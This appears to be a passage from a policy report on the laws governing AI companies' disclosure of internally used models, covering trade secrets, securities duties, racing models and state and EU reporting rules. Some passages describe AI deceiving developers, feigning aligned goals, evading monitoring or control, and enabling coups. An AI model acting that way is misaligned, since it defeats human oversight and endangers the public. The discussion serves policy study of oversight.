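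A legislature can therefore avoid much of the problem by stating in advance what it will publish. But Monsanto got permission to sell its pesticides in exchange for its data, whereas a company that uses a model only in-house is not asking for permission to sell anything. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each brand of cigarette. The judges did not accept that being allowed to sell cigarettes there was adequate compensation for losing the recipes. A developer ordered to publish the training method of an unreleased model would have a stronger argument.

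The trade secret objection is much weaker when a company reports in confidence, because a training method loses its value when it is published, not when a regulator reads about it. Even when the government has taken a trade secret, courts usually award compensation rather than forbid the disclosure. Compensation for a frontier training method could run to billions of dollars, which might deter a state from publishing it.

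Companies also worry that an agency will have to give their reports to anyone who asks. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and the Supreme Court widened that exemption in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for each shop's revenue from the food-stamp programme. Lower courts had required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test and held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has assured the owner of privacy.

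An internal-use report sent to a federal agency under such an assurance would almost certainly qualify, at least for the parts about training methods and computing. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal officials to reveal trade secrets without legal authority. These rules weaken the argument that companies must conceal capabilities from regulators to prevent leaks. They do not protect against hackers, though. State agencies follow their own public-records laws and any confidentiality clauses in the AI statutes.

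xAI is now testing how far a state can go in demanding public disclosure. California's AB 2013, passed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of the data they used for training. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the law takes its trade secrets and compels it to speak. A federal judge refused to block enforcement while the case continues, and xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse that refusal on November 18, 2026. The court had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* California defends the law as serving "an important governmental interest" in transparency, as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports.

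The summaries that AB 2013 requires are fairly general. According to Popular AI, an illustrator could learn a dataset's source and when the company collected it, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works. If courts decide that requiring even these summaries amounts to taking a trade secret, states will find it very hard to make developers publish details of their internal research. A ruling for California would settle less about internal research, because the law applies only to systems offered to the public. The appeal also concerns only a temporary order, so it may leave the constitutional questions open.

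### What a company must tell its investors

US securities law does not require a listed company to reveal everything that might affect its share price. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), Basic had publicly and falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. The Supreme Court held that the denials could be fraud but that silence is not misleading without a duty to disclose. Basic could lawfully have answered "no comment", and an AI company can give the same answer to a question about an unreleased model.

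The Court also explained that information is material, meaning important enough for these rules to apply, if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly changing the total mix of information available. For an uncertain event, this depends on how probable the event is and how much it would matter. A 10% chance of a discovery that would double a company's value can be material, while a certain saving of a few million dollars at a very large company usually is not.

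Even a saving as large as the scheduling formula's can fall below that line. If Google's computers cost $50 billion a year, the formula's 0.7% saving would be worth $350 million. That would be about a third of one percent of the roughly $100 billion profit that Alphabet, Google's parent company, made in 2024, so investors would have had little claim to hear about it.

A company that does speak must avoid half-truths, which are statements that mislead because of what they omit. The Supreme Court distinguished these from pure omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil, and its reports did not discuss an international rule that would sharply restrict the fuel's use in ships. Shareholders sued for fraud after the share price fell. The Court held unanimously that they could not sue under the main anti-fraud rule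 over a pure omission, even if the company should have reported the matter. They had to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. In the Court's example, a child who ate a whole cake tells his parents a half-truth if he says he had dessert, but makes a pure omission if he says nothing.

Public companies still have to report on subjects that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) specifies, including their business, the main risks of investing in them, and known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. The SEC can act against a company that leaves these out. Investors have stronger rights when a company registers shares for sale, because buyers can then sue over the omission of a required material fact without having to show that the omission made another statement misleading. A private company files none of these reports, but it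 too is barred from defrauding people who buy its shares.

These rules do less to expose hidden capabilities than hidden problems. Someone who buys shares from a company that is concealing good news gets a better deal than expected and has few grounds to sue. When Anthropic's shares began trading with the Riemann proof still unannounced, any investors who lost money by not knowing were more likely to be early sellers than buyers.

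### What Anthropic and SpaceX have told investors

Anthropic's preparations for selling shares show what these duties can lead a company to disclose. The company had already volunteered some information about internal use in June 2026, when Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. That same month, Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, almost five months before the public saw Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

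Anthropic then revised one passage twice within about two weeks, and Zinner (2026) compares the versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. It also told investors that it might "imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). On November 10 it announced that it had determined the threshold was met.

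The threshold concerns the overall pace of progress, not the productivity of individual researchers. Anthropic meets it if it observes or expects two years of normal progress in one, if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and if the trend seems likely to accelerate progress further. Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on current models. A day earlier, the system card for its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had said that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card assessed a single model, while the determination concerned where the company's research is heading.

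The November 2 change may reflect the rule against half-truths. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a lawsuit against Alphabet proceed because the company had described privacy problems as a possible risk when, according to the complaint, it had already found one in its social network Google+. After that decision, a careful lawyer would not let a company warn that it "may" miss an acceleration if it had already missed one. Comments from SEC staff or new internal data could also explain the change.

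Zinner found no separate announcement of the threshold determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Investors' need for accurate information therefore seems to have led Anthropic to disclose an important fact about its internal research that it had not publicised elsewhere. This is the best evidence that securities law can limit concealment. But Anthropic gave investors little detail. It did not tell them which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

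Anthropic was more forthcoming about dangers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that as Claude does more of the company's work, people may lose sight of some processes and find them hard to understand or control. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the company said it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely on its own without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.

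A warning about AI that improves itself can also attract investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads self-improving AI as the core of the business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals without such AI. He thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business. IT之家 mentions the opposite suspicion, that the talk of imminent self-improvement was publicity. An invented claim is unlikely, because Anthropic could be sued over false statements in the filing, and the legal protection that listed companies normally have for forecasts does not cover an initial public offering. But the SEC does not verify what companies write, and the cover page includes the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy.

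SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, described its AI to investors mainly as a product and a reason to build more data centres. In its registration statement, SpaceX said that real-time access to posts on the social network X made its Grok model more truthful. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reports that SpaceX also told investors about the next Grok, which it expected to have "multiple trillions of parameters" and be a "step change" in reasoning. This disclosed the rough size of an unreleased model, which SpaceX could have tried to keep as a trade secret. But SpaceX was also asking for money to expand its computing capacity, and investors would want to know what the capacity was for.

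### A listed company that halves its training costs

Suppose a listed company has annual revenue of $30 billion and costs of $28 billion, including $6 billion for training. An internal model finds a way to train equally good models at half the cost. If the company keeps its plans the same, it will save $3 billion a year, and its operating profit will rise from $2 billion to $5 billion. Even if engineers think there is only a 50% chance that the method will work on full-sized models, the expected gain is $1.5 billion a year, which nearly any investor would want to know about.

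Federal law still does not require the company to announce the discovery that day. The SEC requires companies to report certain events within four business days, such as major acquisitions and bankruptcy, but a technical breakthrough is not one of them. Stock exchanges have stricter rules. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, requires companies to disclose material information promptly except in unusual circumstances, but investors generally cannot sue over a breach. By contrast, a company listed in the EU must publish inside information as soon as possible, though it may delay if disclosure would harm its legitimate interests, the delay would not mislead the public and it can keep the information confidential.

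In the United States, the duty to disclose arises with the company's next regular report. SEC rules require a company to disclose events that it knows are reasonably likely to cause a material change in the relationship between its costs and revenue. A $3 billion fall in costs would qualify once the company had good reason to expect it. The company would have to report the likely effect on costs but not the training method, so it could comply and keep its trade secret. Rivals would still learn that such a saving was possible.

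The duty may never arise if the company spends the savings on more training, because it would get twice as much training for the same $6 billion and its costs and profit would not change. The benefit would appear later, as better models. Rules based on financial results are therefore better at revealing private returns that a company takes as profit than returns it uses to speed up its research. The returns used for research matter most to the argument about compounding leads.

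What the company says in the meantime could create a duty to say more. If executives knew that the cost of training a model had just halved but told investors that each new model would cost more to train than the last, they could be telling a half-truth. They would be safer not discussing training costs. They also could not tell a fund manager privately, because a rule called Regulation FD generally prohibits listed companies from giving material information to selected investors before making it public.

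Insiders may not trade on the discovery, whether or not the company has to announce it. In the closest precedent, a mining company called Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole in Ontario in November 1963 and found exceptionally rich ore. It kept the find secret for months while it bought the surrounding land, and some of its managers and employees bought its shares. In 1968 a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason for its silence but held that insiders who knew of the find had to either disclose it or refrain from trading the shares. By the same reasoning, an AI company could keep its cheaper training method secret to preserve its lead, but until it disclosed the method, neither the company nor its engineers could buy its shares from investors who did not know about it.

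Secrecy is harder for companies that pay staff in shares, because company policies usually prevent people with material information from selling as well as buying. Hundreds of researchers might have to wait to sell until the information is public. They can avoid some of the difficulty by arranging sales before they learn anything material, but people who work on frontier models may rarely be able to do so. The longer the company keeps the secret, the more its employees will want it to make an announcement.

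The restriction can extend to other companies' shares. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld the theory that a person commits fraud by secretly trading on an employer's or client's confidential information, even in the shares of a company to which the person owes no duty. An engineer who knew from confidential work that training had become cheaper, and expected demand for chips to fall as a result, could not safely bet against Nvidia. Such a bet could be very profitable. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day in January 2025, after investors learned how cheaply DeepSeek seemed to have trained its models.

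## Who is harmed by concealment and who by disclosure

The law leaves most decisions about disclosing a capability to the company that has it, which will mainly consider its own gains and losses. Concealment may harm people who need the information to prepare for the capability or to check that it is safe. Disclosure may also harm people outside the company if it helps someone steal the capability or leads competitors to race carelessly.

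### Private and social value

Suppose secrecy preserves $300 million of a company's lead and announcing a capability would bring in $200 million. The company keeps quiet and is $100 million better off. But if the announcement would have prompted banks and hospitals to repair their software and avoid $500 million in losses, silence leaves society as a whole $400 million worse off. The company has no financial reason to count the $500 million, because the banks and hospitals would not have paid it for the warning.

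The $300 million may also overstate what society gains from the secret, since part of it may be sales the company takes from rivals. But companies would do less research if they could never keep the gains to themselves, which is a common justification for trade secret law.

A company can also disclose too much. If an announcement would earn it $400 million but push its rivals to skip safety tests, at an expected cost to everyone else of $1 billion, the company will make the announcement anyway. So the gap between private and social value does not by itself show that companies are too secretive. Whether they are depends on how likely and serious the particular harms are.

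### Too little time to prepare

Stix and colleagues write that AI progress over the past decade was public and fairly predictable, which gave governments some chance to plan. They fear that this will end if a company uses unreleased models to automate its research. In their example, better algorithms normally cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If AI helped cut it to a ninth, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. Better algorithms require no new data centres, so outsiders who track construction and chip purchases would miss the change.

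The example looks realistic given METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. How much warning people lose then depends on how long companies keep capabilities secret. In AI Futures Project's April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed that companies typically announced a frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed.

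This argument is weakest in assuming that people would use the extra time. A government that learns of a capability nine months early may do nothing, and some preparations take years. Early warning helps most when someone can act on it quickly, for example by replacing vulnerable cryptography. Stix and colleagues also note that researchers can report only what they can measure, so even an open company may not warn of an ability its tests miss.

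### Too few people to check the system

In his essay, Kokotajlo defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that the first company to build AGI will keep it secret for some months while using it to develop more powerful systems. The company's leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government shutdown.

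If the AI were kept secret, only a few dozen people would have to work out whether it was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously, and would be motivated to believe that they themselves had not been reckless. The AI might also be pretending to share their goals. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a superhuman AI that is misaligned (its goals differ from those its developers intended) while the people in charge believe it is safe. He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem.

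He compares such a project to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Some of its physicists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, and others correctly calculated that it would not. A small group working in secret can therefore answer a grave question correctly, but these physicists could work from known laws of physics. AI Futures Project argues that there are no comparable laws for predicting which goals a neural network will develop in training, so a secret AGI project would have to rely more on speculation.

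There is some evidence that outsiders find problems that developers miss. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers also found ways around safeguards when Anthropic and OpenAI gave them access to non-public versions.

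These testers needed access to the systems, and the companies gave it to them without opening the systems to the public. A press release about an unreleased model's capabilities would not have revealed the same flaws. The evidence therefore supports giving access to skilled outsiders more than making public announcements. Kokotajlo wants companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use. That would produce far more scrutiny than a few invited testers can. But the ten-thousandth researcher would probably find much less than the tenth, and each additional researcher is another possible source of leaks.

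### Power in a few hands

A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plot. Stix and colleagues worry that a company executive and a few trusted researchers could instead use an advanced internal model to plan operations, write propaganda or break into computer systems. Outsiders would not know that the group had such a model, so they would not be on guard against it.

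*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes a fuller version of the argument and describes three dangers. AI workers might be loyal to one leader instead of to an institution, someone might build hidden loyalties into widely used systems, or a few people might have sole access to abilities useful for seizing power. Concealment matters most for sole access, because others cannot object to an ability they have never heard of. A head of state could assemble a loyal AI workforce openly, and a model with hidden loyalties might be well known and used daily, so people would have to inspect the model to find those loyalties.

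For a secret group to overpower everyone else, its AI would have to be far better than anything available to rival companies or the government. A commenter on the forum post *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* doubts that AI will improve that suddenly and expects plenty of competition. In November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same famous conjecture on the same day, neither seemed far ahead. The commenter's objection would be much weaker if compounding research gains let one company get far ahead. Even then, the group would have to use its technical superiority to gain control of soldiers, courts and officials. Stix and colleagues offer only hypothetical scenarios of how that might happen.

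Telling the government might not prevent this kind of harm. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a secret project to bring in the White House early, because a president who already knows will regard a later whistleblower as a traitor. A confidential report to the executive branch would then reach only people who already knew. To prevent the harm, a legislature, a court or the public would have to know at least that the capability existed and who controlled it.

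### Rivals who misjudge each other

Secrecy also forces rivals to guess how far ahead the others are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of intercontinental missiles in the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By the time it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Khrushchev had lied rather than stayed silent, but the lie worked only because the true number was secret.

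Accurate information can also speed up a race. The United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme until Sputnik was launched in October 1957. It then gave its own delayed programme priority and launched a satellite within four months. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. Both cases have other possible explanations, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate a mathematical model that builds on an earlier one designed for AI.

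### A model of a race to build AI

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

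A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *h* to the other teams, where *h* measures hostility. At *h* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *h* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety *s*. The other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, so winning is worth about *s* − *Δ* to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *h*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

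*s* − *Δ* ≤ (1 − *h*)*s*, which means *s* ≤ *Δ*/*h*.

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without letting the other team overtake it. It therefore sets its safety level *s* to its lead divided by the level of hostility, *Δ*/*h*, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. At maximum hostility, a leader that is 0.9 ahead accepts a 10% chance of disaster, while one that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70% chance.

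If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners because they expect to be behind. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that do not even know their own capability, perhaps because nobody knows how hard AI is to build. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Hostility (*h*) | Importance of capability (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
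|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but a company that has built and tested a model cannot return to it, so the practical choice is between the last two columns. Making capabilities public lowers the risk in the first row, where hostility is moderate and cutting corners can easily make up for a lack of skill. It raises the risk in the second and fourth rows, where capability matters more. At maximum hostility, it never lowers the risk.

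When capabilities are private, the danger of a reckless winner arises only if both teams are weak. When they are public, it arises if the teams are close in capability, whether they are weak or strong. As the range of possible capabilities widens, two weak teams become less common than two close ones.

### When luck matters

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck by making the chance of winning

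1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)),

where *d* is a team's lead in score and *m* is how decisive that lead is. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 88% of the time if *m* is 10. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners does little to improve a team's chances, so teams take more care.

When information is public, teams that discover they are far apart compete less, but teams that discover they are close take greater risks. In one simulation with high hostility, public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is useful in early, uncertain research and dangerous near the end of a race, when everyone knows what they have to do to win.

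The leading AI companies now seem close in capability, and reliable ways of improving AI models would make a small lead more decisive. Under those conditions, secrecy is the better choice in these theoretical models. But the companies already learn a lot about one another from the AI models they release, and another disclosure adds to the danger only if it changes what rivals believe.

Both models also fix each team's capability in advance, so a rival cannot copy what is disclosed or respond by spending more. This makes the models too favourable to openness. They are biased towards secrecy in another respect, because they leave out what outsiders might do with the information, such as finding a flaw or imposing a safety rule. The percentages are useful for comparing situations but are not estimates of the real risk from AI.

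*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) offers another model of a technology race, in which the laggard gives up one risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for winning are high, this bargain prevents a race only for some sizes of gap between the two. Rivals would struggle to negotiate it without some idea of how large the gap was.

### Does openness still speed up the race?

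In *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) thinks that openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. But openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race to develop AI so close that no team could win it while using a safety method that takes time or limits performance. A company with a two-month lead could delay training for six weeks, as Anthropic did in November 2026, and still be ahead, but a company with a two-week lead would fall behind.

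Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for similar reasons but had changed his mind by 2025. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless of what a company announces, and that the Chinese government will find out about a secret American project anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

This argument is more convincing about foreign governments than about other American companies, which do not have national spy agencies working for them. Companies can also race somewhat harder by moving chips from serving customers to research. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could avoid provoking this by publishing a normalised or general figure for the share of its computing power that goes to internal models, or by giving the details only to regulators or to outside experts bound by confidentiality.

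Publishing such figures late would also make them less useful to rivals. If leads last about three months, a six-month-old figure is little guide to who is ahead now. But each month of delay also gives the public a month less warning. A company could avoid most of this conflict by telling a regulator immediately and the public later.

### Theft, dangerous methods and the cost of reporting

Announcing a powerful unreleased model might also attract thieves. In *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, Acharya and Delaney describe internal models as a prime target for hostile states and argue that the industry's security is probably too weak to protect them. But such states can identify the companies worth attacking without an announcement. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, despite the secrecy of the American programme.

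The risk of theft is a stronger reason to withhold technical details than to hide that a model exists. It also gives a company a reason to tell its own government more, because the government cannot help protect a model it does not know about. Acharya and Delaney want the US government to learn more about internal systems and to use its intelligence to help defend them. But an agency that collected secrets from every frontier developer would also become a target, so it should not ask for weights, code or training details that it does not need.

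Publishing some information could help an attacker who has stolen nothing. But companies can often give a warning without publishing a dangerous method, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they reported weaknesses in cryptography. Charnock and colleagues apply a similar distinction to safety measures. A general account of how a company trains a model to behave well is unlikely to expose a particular weakness, but an exact description of the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour could show an attacker, or the model itself, how to avoid it.

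Reporting also takes staff time, which costs a small company proportionally more. A reporting programme that cost $2 million a year would take a tenth of the revenue of a company with sales of $20 million, whereas Anthropic took in $2 million about every 16 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Charnock and colleagues do not estimate the actual cost but expect most of it to come at the start, when a company has to inventory its internal models. Exempting small companies would solve most of the problem, although it would also excuse a small company with an unusually dangerous model from reporting.

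A duty to publish could make companies less careful. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company might avoid examining its own practices too closely if it had to publish whatever it found. It might also point to a rival's weaker safeguards to justify its own. Confidential reviews reduce the first problem because a company that finds faults risks less embarrassment, though it may still fear how a regulator would respond.

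### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from regulators

Most of the harms of disclosure come from what rivals, thieves or attackers would do with the information. These harms can justify withholding training methods, exact safeguards and some current figures from the public. They justify withholding the same things from a regulator only if the regulator is likely to leak them or lose them to hackers. A company that uses this defence should be able to say what would leak, who would use it and why a more general report would not solve the problem.

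A company may also want to hide a capability because the regulator might restrict it. From society's point of view, this justifies secrecy only if the regulator would probably make a bad decision. Officials may indeed overreact to a frightening capability, but the company is poorly placed to judge whether they would, since it would profit from avoiding even a sensible restriction. The company can also challenge a bad decision in court or in public, whereas a regulator cannot correct the company's mistakes with a capability it doesn't know about.

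Confidential reporting would address some harms of concealment better than others. It would give governments time to prepare and help them avoid misjudging a company's progress. It would do little to make a model safer if the regulator had nobody able to evaluate it, and outside testers would still need access. Stix and colleagues propose sharing information about internal systems with selected agencies and with company staff who have security clearance. That could expose an executive who was misusing a model, but it would be a poor safeguard if the executive and the government were working together.

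The public therefore needs some information of its own, though much less than a regulator does. Kokotajlo proposes that companies keep the weights secret but let the public know what their latest systems can do and read their argument that the systems are safe. Under his plan, a company whose internal models reached a set score on chosen benchmarks would have to start publishing their best results. Rivals would then learn how far ahead the company was, which, judging by the racing models, could be dangerous in a close contest. Publishing broad ranges instead of exact scores would reduce that danger but make it easier for a company to hide a sudden jump within a range.

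## What companies must now report about internal use

No US federal statute requires an AI company to tell the government about a model it uses only in-house. California has required some reporting on internal use since January 1, 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act may cover such models, though lawyers disagree about its scope. The three state laws address the risk of disasters, so a company can obey all of them without telling anyone how much its AI speeds up its research.

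### The federal reporting duty of 2023

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as an addition). A hundred thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would reach that threshold in about 12 days. Companies had to report how they protected the training from attack, who owned and held the weights, and how the model performed in tests for dangerous abilities.

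The reporting duty began with training, so it covered even models that a company never released. But companies did not have to report what they later used the models for. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting the reports every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The order is no longer in force, but Illinois uses the same threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out, and so do California and New York. The threshold is convenient because a company can calculate a model's training compute in advance. But better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given result. If they cut it to a third each year, the rate Stix and colleagues treat as normal, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ a year later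 and fall outside the state laws. A company whose AI is good at improving algorithms would be able to train such a model below the threshold sooner.

### California's three-month summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more computing power than the law's threshold. Computing power used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The rules on internal use apply only to large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

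This revenue test is better at identifying companies that sell AI than companies that keep it in-house. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train a model of any size without having to report its internal use to California, because it has nothing to sell and therefore little revenue. It would still have to report the most serious safety incidents.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

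- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company protects the weights of unreleased models and reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally".

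Every three months, the company must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. Under SB 53, the company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the agency in writing, without the agency's approval. The law sets no minimum contents for the summary, which could range from a description of each internal model and its test results to a single page concluding that the risks are low.

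A model that doubles the pace of a company's research is not a catastrophic risk under this definition. The company would have to mention the speedup only if it affected an assessment of something else, such as the chance that a model would evade control. When Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that its progress had accelerated, it may have publicly disclosed information that SB 53 would not have required it to report even to Cal OES.

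The public learns much less than the agency does. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, but defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If a company never releases a model, the public may see only the company's general framework. The company can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the framework if it keeps the full text for five years and explains, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why.

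The summaries of internal use that companies send to Cal OES might never be read outside that agency. Cal OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them, and they are exempt from California's public-records law. The California Legislature's list of documents that state officials may pass on to lawmakers, the governor and the federal government includes incident reports and reports from employees but not these summaries. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from January 1, 2027 will cover only incidents.

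These protections leave companies little reason to hide a capability from Cal OES. A leak is possible but publication is unlikely, and SB 53 does not let the agency stop a company from using a model. A company might still fear that alarming summaries would lead to stricter laws. But the same protections also limit a summary's usefulness, because the few officials who read it have no clear authority to warn the legislature about what they learn.

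### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches SB 53 almost word for word, including the thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the three-month summaries, but it gives the state's regulator more tools than SB 53 does.

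Large developers will have to file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must renew it at least every two years, and the office will publish a list of the companies that have filed. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and the people officials can contact, so the office will know which companies to question but not which models they have.

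A company will need the office's agreement to report less often than every three months. The office can share the summaries with other parts of government and consider further reporting requirements. If the summaries are uninformative, it could try to require, for example, a list of internal models without waiting for a new statute.

New York is also stricter about deadlines. A developer there has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days from discovery. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both also require the report to state whether the incident involved internal use.

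Few incidents would qualify, however. The states' shared definition covers stolen weights or loss of control only if someone is hurt. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which could be more than $1 billion in property damage with no injuries. Otherwise, a company has to report an incident in which nobody was hurt only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must have occurred outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that openly ignored its instructions but hurt nobody might not qualify.

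Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from before the bill became law, requires the same three-month summaries and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The bill goes further than the other two states' laws mainly by requiring independent audits.

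### When own use counts in the EU

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI systems, such as coding agents, from the general-purpose models inside them. The Act covers a system when a company sells it or "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. Kwon and Casper conclude that deploying a system internally in the EU can trigger the Act's obligations.

It is less clear whether the separate rules for general-purpose models apply, because they depend on a company "placing on the market" the model itself. But under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when the company that made it builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this covers most models in serious internal use, since companies connect them to tools and infrastructure before giving them real work.

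The same recital makes an exception for a model used in purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with "systemic risk" should always have to meet the relevant obligations. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A frontier model would therefore probably not qualify for the exception. A company could still contest this, because recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

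A company might instead argue that its internal use is research. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development done before a system or model is on the market or in service. Kwon and Casper doubt that either exemption covers a model used to speed up commercial AI development. Such work is aimed at making products, and a model doing it is already in service. But a company could reply that using a model on research is part of how it tests and improves that model, and no court has settled the matter.

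A company whose staff use a model only in California could also say that it has not put the model into service in the EU.

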